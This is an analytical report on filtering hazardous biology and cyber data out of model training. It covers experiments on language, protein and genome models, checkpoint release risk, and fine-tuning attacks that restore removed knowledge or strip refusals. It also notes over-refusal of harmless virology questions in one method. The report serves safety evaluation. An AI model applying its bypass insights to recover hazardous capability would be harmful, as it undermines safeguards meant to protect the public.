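A filter that starts only in mid-training would probably come too late. The base model would already have learned the facts, and the last pretraining checkpoint would predate the filter. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack data from mid-training and reinforcement learning. The same concern applies there, although the biology results may not carry over to hacking.

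An earlier checkpoint isn't necessarily much weaker than the finished model. Before mid-training, the unfiltered model scored only about 2 points lower on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and did much better at predicting the last word of a passage.

### A model with a filter in pretraining only

Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, then trains the model on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered mid-training data. The unfiltered data contains many scientific papers, because the developer wants the model to do well on science tests.

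Deep Ignorance gives a rough idea of how much hazardous text might return this way. The 80,000 mid-training documents that the team's classifier scored highest came to about 150 million tokens, or 0.3% of the mid-training data. At the same rate, the hypothetical model would read about 1.5 billion such tokens, roughly five times as many as the team used in its main fine-tuning attack. The developer then publishes five sets of weights:

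| Published weights | High-scoring hazardous text read in training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint halfway through pretraining | Only what the filter missed | None |
| Checkpoint at the end of pretraining | Only what the filter missed | None |
| Checkpoint halfway through mid-training | About 750 million more tokens | None |
| Final base model | About 1.5 billion more tokens | None |
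| Assistant | The same as the base model, plus any in the post-training data | Yes |

The developer's model card states, "We filtered our pretraining data to remove hazardous biological content." This is true, but it describes only the two pretraining checkpoints, which few people apart from researchers would download. The base model and the assistant were both trained on the unfiltered papers. Many readers would take "pretraining" to mean everything before post-training, and so assume the sentence covers the base model.

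How much knowledge the base model would regain is uncertain. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model gained almost nothing on the cloze test in mid-training, but it already had most of the knowledge the test measures. A filtered model would have much more to learn from the same papers, so the small gain doesn't show that an unfiltered mid-training stage does little harm.

The closest evidence is the team's attack with the 80,000 deleted documents, which restored less knowledge than the WMDP papers did. The attack made two passes over those documents alone, whereas mid-training would include them once among many others. Mid-training would also include millions of lower-scoring documents that the filter would have removed. Partial recovery seems likely, but testing this would require training a model on the combination.

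A more useful sentence in the model card would name each stage and the published weights that came after it. OpenAI's gpt-oss card, for example, describes a filter "in pre-training" and then goes directly to post-training. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran a separate mid-training stage or counted one as part of pretraining and filtered that too.

Earlier checkpoints can also be more dangerous. A developer might add a filter halfway through pretraining, after the model had already learned the hazardous material from the first half of the corpus. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that received safety interventions from different points in pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the models did best when the interventions began at the start or 20% of the way through. Any checkpoint saved before the interventions began would have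 had none of them.

According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), later training can suppress, even unintentionally, the effect of text a model was trained on earlier. The final base model might then do badly on a dangerous subject that an intermediate checkpoint still handles well, and a developer who tested only the final weights would miss the checkpoint's capability.

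### Whether to release them

The best argument for releasing a base model is that outsiders could check the filtering claim by testing the model for hazardous knowledge without refusals getting in the way. With checkpoints from between training stages, they could also see whether a later stage reintroduced that knowledge. This evidence would be especially useful when the developer keeps its training data secret.

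The extra risk may also be small if the assistant is already public. Refusals are easy to remove, so a base model saves an attacker only a little work. Base models are also awkward for novices to use. The Deep Ignorance models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, and someone looking for help with a weapon would probably prefer an assistant whose refusals someone else had removed.

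This reply is weaker when the developer added a more demanding defence after pretraining, such as circuit breaking. If a company published versions with and without it, an attacker could avoid the defence by downloading the version without it. EleutherAI published both, but for research, and *Deep Ignorance* describes the released models as less capable than existing open-weight models of similar size. The unfiltered model had 225 downloads in a month. Publishing both versions of a frontier model would be much harder to justify.

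The case for withholding base models and intermediate checkpoints depends on when in training the developer applied the safeguard. If the developer filtered the data at every stage, neither the base model nor the assistant has the hazardous knowledge, and withholding the base model does little except keep people from using a version without refusal training. If the developer instead tried to remove the knowledge after the model had learned it, the base model and earlier checkpoints still contain it, and publishing them would undo the removal.

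### Tests before release

A developer could start by testing the model's hazardous knowledge at the end of each training stage and wherever the filter changed. Refusal tests are useless for a base model, and a chat-based test could make it appear to lack knowledge when it has only failed to follow the instructions. To avoid this problem, the developer could use cloze questions or first give the base model a small amount of instruction training, as a capable attacker would.

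Each published checkpoint also needs its own adversarial fine-tuning test, because an attacker can start from whichever one is easiest to retrain. The attack should include text the filter removed. At the earlier estimate of about $170 per attack, attacking all 112 checkpoints of a single Deep Ignorance model once would cost around $19,000, compared with $476,000 for EleutherAI's compute contract covering all the project's pretraining runs. Attacks on a much larger model would cost more, but a developer could test a few checkpoints around the stage boundaries and publish only those.

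Testing with one attack recipe isn't enough to establish tamper resistance, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proves that complete filtering makes a model's weights independent of the deleted text. But this doesn't determine how quickly the model can learn the subject later, and it may already have learned much of what it needs from harmless text.

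The paper also describes a way to rescale some of the weights in a model's attention layers without changing its answers. In short attacks of 293 steps, this rescaling alone made an unfiltered model learn hazardous biology more slowly than a filtered one. A checkpoint could therefore look resistant because of the scale of its weights, which an attacker could change without any training. Developers would need to vary the attack's settings, including this rescaling, before treating slow relearning as evidence that the filter worked.

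The most relevant comparison for the release decision is between the base model and the assistant with its refusals removed. If both reach similar scores after the same attacks, withholding the base model achieves little once the assistant is public. If the base model or an earlier checkpoint scores clearly higher, the developer has found a risk that testing the assistant alone would have missed.

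## Later experiments on filtering in language models

Deep Ignorance tested one subject, one model size and filters that delete whole documents. Other researchers have since varied the subject, the model size and the unit of text removed, and some have combined filtering with other methods. Most of these experiments use small models. The largest model trained from scratch, among those whose size was reported, had 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the Deep Ignorance models and far fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

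### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Anthropic published its own matched comparison in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models trained from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary data, and the other on data from which a classifier had removed text about CBRN weapons. The team replaced the removed text with text from a larger pool, so both models were trained on the same number of examples.

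On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would yield:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by more than that. The filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin, getting about three more questions wrong out of every hundred. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

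The comparison of classifiers may be more useful to other developers than the headline number. The team first tested several classifiers on documents written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the forbidden content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 penalises both missed documents and false alarms). A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried a two-step filter that combined it with the small model. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked best.

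Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. Whatever the cause, a developer that reports only high classifier accuracy hasn't shown that its filter changes what a model learns.

The post describes the model as "medium" in size, without a parameter count, and leaves fine-tuning attacks to future work. The lack of fine-tuning tests matters less for Anthropic, which doesn't publish Claude's weights, than for developers who release their models' weights. In a later post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer who publishes a single set of weights already gives everyone the same capabilities, so this drawback is a weaker reason to avoid filtering.

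### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also removes the harmless text in them, and it misses dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Models can learn even from short passages. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, test filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their example, an article about greenhouse farming mentions food poisoning once. A document filter has to keep or delete the entire article, but a token filter can blank out the one phrase. A classifier labels every token in the corpus, and the developer then treats the unwanted tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model can read those tokens as context but doesn't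 learn to predict them. With removal, the developer also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small show almost no dangerous skills, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Because labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. The classifier's output differed from the labels about 11% of the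 time.

The main measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The model trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size.

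The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. Larger models in the study also trained on more text, so the largest used something like 900 times as much computing power as the smallest. A factor of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. The large gap between the two methods is easier to trust than the exact number.

Other tests were consistent with the loss results. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked about them. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not visibly affect scores in other subjects.

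### What relearning costs

The factor of 7,000 measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from filtered data, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach the model medicine afterwards.

To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

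All of the methods became less resistant to relearning as the models grew, though filtering weakened less than unlearning. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to relearn the targeted knowledge. Filtering therefore gets more effective with scale at limiting what a model learns in pretraining, but at preventing relearning it improves only in comparison with RMU, an unlearning method.

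Rathi and Radford also tested whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse, a concern Meta had raised about filtering toxic text from Llama 2's data. After the same training, the model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think the task is easy after token removal because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

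### DETER: suppressing a subject during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggested that methods for making models resist tampering might work better if developers ran them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try a simple version of this in *DETER*. They first rank documents by medical content and delete the most medical ones, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the deleted text, which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text worse.

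They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers, as Rathi and Radford had done. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting medical papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
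| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20. Its advantage grew with each increase in model size, while the figure for document filtering alone fell slightly. General loss hardly changed. The models became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but at the largest size the decline was smaller than with token filtering.

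These amounts of text are small. The hazardous papers in the main Deep Ignorance attack averaged about 6,200 tokens. At that length, an attacker would need about 16 papers to cancel the effect of document filtering in the largest model, and about 335 to cancel suppression as well. Anyone could download that many medical papers in an afternoon. Glarou and Jaggi point out that with every method, the model reached the unfiltered model's loss within their attack budget, and that with suppression it did so after training on text equal to 0.01% of the pretraining data.

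These results look much worse for filtering than those in Deep Ignorance, where 305 million tokens did not fully close the gap. The difference probably comes from the measure, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many of the facts that an exam would test. The unfiltered model is also easy to match, since with 1 billion parameters and about 20 billion training tokens it has learned little medicine.

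Results on medical exam questions were more mixed. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed models still did worse than models with document filtering alone, but no longer did worse than models with token filtering. The factor of 20 therefore depends a good deal on using loss to decide when an attack has succeeded. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and used a milder form of suppression at the largest model size. They caution that the trends may not extend to dangerous subjects or bigger models.

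A developer who used this method would have to store and train on the text it wanted the model not to learn. Classifier mistakes would also do more damage, because the developer would actively train the model to perform badly on any harmless documents the filter caught.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Token Inoculation takes almost the opposite approach. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the material it is meant to withhold. They train finished assistants further on the hazardous biology papers that WMDP's creators had collected, which is close to what the Deep Ignorance team did to attack its filtered models. Unlike that team, they put a special marker token in front of each hazardous sentence.

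The second step trains the model on the same dangerous questions with and without the marker just before the answer. The model learns to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse otherwise. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so users should see only refusals.

On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the method cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. The average over harmless biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the marked answers cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but the harmless average dropped to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions. When the marked model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions but also 30% of the harmless virology questions.

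Lee and colleagues assume that a company serves the model and exclude attackers who hold the weights. In their tests, typing the marker into a question didn't help users, and the model refused slightly more often. But someone with the weights could put the marker at the start of the model's answer, where training had linked it to hazardous content, or fine-tune the refusals away. All the hazardous knowledge would still be in the model, and the marker would make it easier to find. The design makes sense for a hosted model, because the company can keep knowledge that makes refusals more precise.

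To test whether knowledge helps a model refuse, Lee and colleagues changed how many of the marked answers were correct. They found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at separating dangerous questions from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this finding, but their models had to make a different distinction, between medicine and everything else. When the filtered models had to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed, they struggled. A developer who filters broadly can probably still teach a model to refuse the whole subject, but probably not to answer only the harmless questions within it.

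*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores a compromise in which a developer confines the hazardous knowledge to one part of the weights and then removes that part. The developer could, in principle, publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users. The experiments removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles from models of up to 254 million parameters and measured only loss, so they provide little evidence about whether the removal would hold in a model worth attacking.

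### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Filtering is based on the assumption that a model won't know what its training text didn't teach. One commenter doubted this in a reply to a post by O'Brien, arguing that someone who knows a lot of chemistry and biology can work out how to make explosives or bioweapons, so a model that can't "just isn't a very smart model". After all, people invented the first such weapons without instructions.

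There is some evidence that models can gain harmful knowledge despite filtering. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that a filter had approved. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on DNA instead of language, harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and common techniques may recover it.

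The objection seems stronger for general principles and planning than for experimental detail. A model that understands chemistry may be able to predict how two substances react, but how a particular virus behaves under particular laboratory conditions is harder to deduce, because scientists know it only from experiments. The people who invented the first weapons also relied on laboratories and years of trial and error. Deep Ignorance mostly targeted experimental detail, which may be one reason it worked.

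Rathi and Radford found that filtering made more difference to larger language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that filtering out viral proteins also did more damage to larger protein models. These results count against a simple version of the objection, in which larger models fill in the gaps more easily and filtering therefore affects them less.

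But these comparisons are only relative to unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The gap can widen even as the filtered model becomes more capable, and the danger of a release depends on what the published model can do, not on how much better an unfiltered version would have been.

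The tests also used models that score at chance on medical exams. Such models can't reason through a long scientific problem, so their failure to reconstruct medicine is weak evidence about models with that ability. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend might reverse in sufficiently capable models, which could learn a subject from a few passages that slipped through the filter or from a few examples found with a search tool.

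They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect the problem. This argument applies only to hosted models.

OpenAI's results for the much larger gpt-oss-120b are inconclusive, since a weak filter could also explain them. A good test would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with at least tens of billions of parameters, before and after fine-tuning, and would let both reason at length and search the web.

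### What Casper and colleagues list as unsolved

Some of the open problems in the survey by Casper and colleagues concern how to build a filter. Web text comes in hundreds of languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Developers also may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality as difficulties, although it describes filtering as promising for open-weight models.

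Casper and colleagues also don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from the passages a filter misses, need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford's experiments partly answer this. Small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, but the developer could compensate by setting the classifier to remove far more text. Losing so much harmless text reduced performance at every model size, though less so for larger models.

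More fundamentally, researchers can't predict which abilities a given body of text will produce. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same limitation, though it calls filtering one of the most durable defences available. Without such predictions, a developer can't know whether removing virology will leave dangerous skills in place, or whether it will weaken the model in some other field that nobody thought to test. The framework recommends combining filtering with other defences, although users can switch off most of those in an open-weight model.

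A model that never learned virology might also be bad at searching for information about it and judging what it finds, just as human novices are worse than experts at finding answers in a field. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models on complex, realistic tasks. If filtering does impair search, it would offer some protection even when the user has web access. Otherwise, it would mainly hinder people who use the model without a search tool.

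## Biological models trained without certain virus data

Some open-weight models are trained on biological sequences instead of text. Several of their developers have left out virus data, and they describe what they removed more precisely than most language-model developers do.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. A protein language model usually learns by predicting letters that its developer has hidden in millions of these strings. The strings for Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* came from three large collections: UniRef, MGnify and the Joint Genome Institute's. Genome models learn in a similar way from DNA, which is written with four letters.

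The model doesn't need labels for what each sequence does. Evolution has weeded out most versions that don't work, so a sequence to which the model gives a low probability would often function badly. A researcher can roughly estimate the damage from a mutation by changing one letter and checking how far the probability falls. Evo 2, a genome model built by the non-profit Arc Institute with NVIDIA and several universities, distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations in a breast cancer gene with over 90% accuracy, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

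Biologists want the weights of such models so they can adapt the models to the proteins or organisms they study. About one in five of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. Developers published weights for only about 23% of these models and shared training data for 46%. Researchers often describe biological models as typically open-weight, but that is true mainly of widely used ones such as Evo 2 and Meta's ESM-2.

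### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 protein models through its servers and has published the weights of a small version, ESM3-open. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins list of regulated pathogens and poisons. It also states that the company filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

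The ESM3 paper, as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), is more precise. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data, along with viral and non-viral sequences on the list, to reduce the model's capability on those sequences. It found that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

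Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They said the exclusion was meant to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". They reported that Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses worse than those of bacteriophages, and that it did poorly at judging how mutations affect human viruses.

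These statements identify a hazard, a method and a measured effect. Another biologist could search the same database for "viruses that infect eukaryotes" and get nearly the same list, because each sequence is labeled with its source organism. OpenAI's phrase for gpt-oss, "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", has no comparable definition, and text doesn't come with such labels. The Arc Institute also published Evo 2's training data, so outsiders can check the exclusion directly. ESM3-open's card is vaguer because it doesn't explain which of the listed proteins "some" refers to.

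Not every developer in the field filters training data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two models trained on data that includes human pathogens. It argues that the models pose much less risk than Evo because they produce numerical summaries of sequences for later analysis rather than new sequences. That lowers one risk, but a model that can't write a viral protein may still help someone choose between candidate mutations.

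### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded data

Black and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing capability to Evo 2. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful human-infecting viruses and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophage genomes to check whether extra training on any viruses would help.

They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 4. They also tested whether each model could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a true escape mutation above one that isn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

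| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training genomes | Perplexity on the 12 test genomes | Escape mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The large improvement on the training genomes could be mostly memorisation. On the test genomes the gain was small, and the difference from the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant. The escape result is more interesting because the model had to apply something it had learned from other viruses to an unfamiliar one. But its score of 0.59 is weak. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, reached 0.8, so an attacker with only this aim would have had little reason to use Evo 2.

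Black and colleagues conclude in their abstract that fine-tuning can get around data exclusion "to some degree". They had to cut the model's maximum sequence length from a million letters to 4,096, so a better-equipped group might get stronger results. They didn't test whether the model could write viral sequences. They also point out that average scores may be the wrong measure, since an attacker can tolerate many failures, and a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something workable might be more dangerous than one with a better average.

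The bigger limitation is that nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained without the data exclusion, so the study can't show how much of the filter's effect was reversed by training on 110 genomes. The training reversed almost all of it if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.6 on escape mutations, but less than a third if it would have scored 0.8.

A poor score on viruses does not prove that a filter caused it. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compared 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins with 33 on cellular ones and found that ESM-2 did systematically worse on the viral ones. Some of Evo 2's weakness on human viruses might therefore have existed without filtering.

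Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viruses excluded from its training data. They looked for knowledge in the model's internal activity as well as its output, which is sensible because a model may hold information that doesn't appear in its ordinary predictions. But they started from the same released model and had no unfiltered model to compare it with.

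### The UK AI Security Institute's matched comparison

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions supplied the missing comparison for proteins. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models from scratch using the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Maiwald had also worked on the Evo 2 study.

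The team trained each model on about 315 billion tokens from a public collection of some 49.5 million protein sequences. They made four filtered versions of the collection, and each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from human-infecting viruses | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from eukaryote-infecting viruses | 130,503 | 0.26% |
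| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and close relatives of those proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The second filter removes the same category of data that Evo 2 excluded. The last filter also removes non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, in case a model could learn about viruses from them. The team trained the smaller models on all of these versions, but at 3 billion parameters it trained only an unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

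Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins at every model size. For non-viral proteins, the change was close to zero. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text.

The same pattern appeared when the team compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The drop wasn't statistically significant in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (with a wide plausible range of 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

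On a third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, the largest filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

The filter was selective, but its effectiveness depended on the virus. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to predict letters in viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The family that includes influenza showed almost no drop. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering can't remove much ability that a model wouldn't have learned anyway. An average over all viruses therefore makes the protection look broader than it was.

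Wider filters had a larger effect, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had about 1.6 times the effect. Narrow filters mostly affected performance on the virus families they removed and left performance on other viruses unchanged.

### What it cost to undo the filter

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The costs below are for the widest filter. They use the paper's assumptions about chip efficiency and a price of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100. The ranges reflect how often the team tested the models.

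| Parameters | Cost to recover prediction of hidden letters | Cost to recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The recovery that used the most compute took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). That is less than half a percent of the compute originally used to train the model, by the usual rule of thumb.

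The recovered models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the gap they had closed. Recovery was also incomplete on some measurements. However, after further training on laboratory data, the largest recovered model came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins, so the recovery seems to have been more than superficial.

A user may not need viral data to regain part of the capability. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model still scored lower when both had received it.

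Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. That seems right for the models they tested, but they trained only one model per setting, all of a single design known to be relatively weak on viruses, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so a full-length run would probably have shown a larger effect. They also tried only one kind of attack, and others may take fewer resources. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm.

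### Why the result differs from Deep Ignorance

The attacks cost about the same even though protein models are small, so computing cost doesn't explain the difference. The estimate of $170 for the Deep Ignorance attack covered four runs, and Maiwald and colleagues put a single full run at around $50. After an attack at that cost, a filtered language model still lagged behind the unfiltered one in knowledge, while a filtered protein model caught up completely with its unfiltered version.

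The training data probably explains more. Organism labels make it easy to specify a filter for viral proteins, and just as easy to find the removed sequences, because anyone can apply the same rule in reverse to the public database and download them. The resulting dataset is small, with fewer than 435,000 short sequences, and all of it is relevant. Hazardous text, by contrast, has to be picked out from the rest of the web. Because the viral sequences are so easy to find, Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding data, but they warn that doing so may not be fair for other kinds of model.

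The choice of tests may also matter. Fine-tuning on viral proteins directly trains a model to predict letters in those proteins, which is one of the abilities tested. This can make recovery look easier, as a similar overlap probably did in Glarou and Jaggi's tests with medical text. It can't be the whole explanation, because the protein models also recovered their ability to predict mutation effects, which they weren't trained to do.

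Filtering may work slightly better on larger models. They learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they also had a wider gap to close, which mattered more. They needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found with medical text. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though even a hundredfold increase on the highest figure would bring it to only about $8,000.

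These models also have different users. A language model might help a novice who couldn't fine-tune anything, but someone who can interpret a protein model's output is more likely to have the skills to retrain it, or to know a colleague who does. Many would have an innocent reason to retrain one, since Black and colleagues note that weakening a model on viruses may hold back vaccine design. METR's worry about a start-up publishing a retrained gpt-oss therefore applies here too.

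If an attacker needs the removed data, restricting access to it may help more than filtering it out of training. Maiwald and colleagues saw some support for this in their results with narrower filters, where the models didn't readily learn about one viral family from the others. Some researchers have proposed keeping most biological data open and controlling access to a small part of what laboratories produce in future. That could keep filters effective for longer against new measurements of dangerous viruses, but it wouldn't affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

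## What the strongest open-weight releases of 2026 say about their training data

Evo 2's developers named the viruses they left out precisely enough for another biologist to repeat the exclusion. Two of the strongest open-weight language models of 2026 came with much less information. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and neither the announcement (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026) nor the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, mentions any filtering of training data. Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves the detection of particular dangers to future models.

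| Model | Document and date | What the developer discloses about training data | Hazard filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Announcement, 16 July 2026 | "Refined training and data recipes", without details | No statement found in this document |
| Kimi K3 | Model card, late July 2026 | No sources, amounts or filters | No statement found in this document |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract of the technical report, 27 July 2026 | The same phrase as in the announcement | No statement found in the abstract |
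| Beam | Technical report, November 2026 | Amount, broad categories, and filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content | General safety filtering only, with detection of "individual harms" planned |

### Kimi K3's documents

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Moonshot credits "refined training and data recipes" with part of the model's efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), repeats the claim. A data recipe usually means the mixture of sources and the rules for choosing among them. It could include a hazard filter, but Moonshot uses the phrase to explain efficiency and does not hint at a filter.

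NVIDIA also offers the model and wrote its own card for it. NVIDIA (2026) entered "Undisclosed" for the amount of training text and images and for how Moonshot had collected and labelled them, and added that Moonshot's card does not disclose specific pretraining datasets. An explicit "undisclosed" is more useful than a missing heading because it shows that someone looked, but it applies only to the card that NVIDIA was working from.

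Moonshot's card comes closest to discussing dangerous requests in a footnote about other companies' models. Moonshot's in-house coding test has 80 tasks, some related to cybersecurity and safety. Safeguards interrupted Claude Fable 5 on 14 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 10, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot reported these numbers because refusals can lower a model's score. It gave no figure for Kimi K3.

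### Outside tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability

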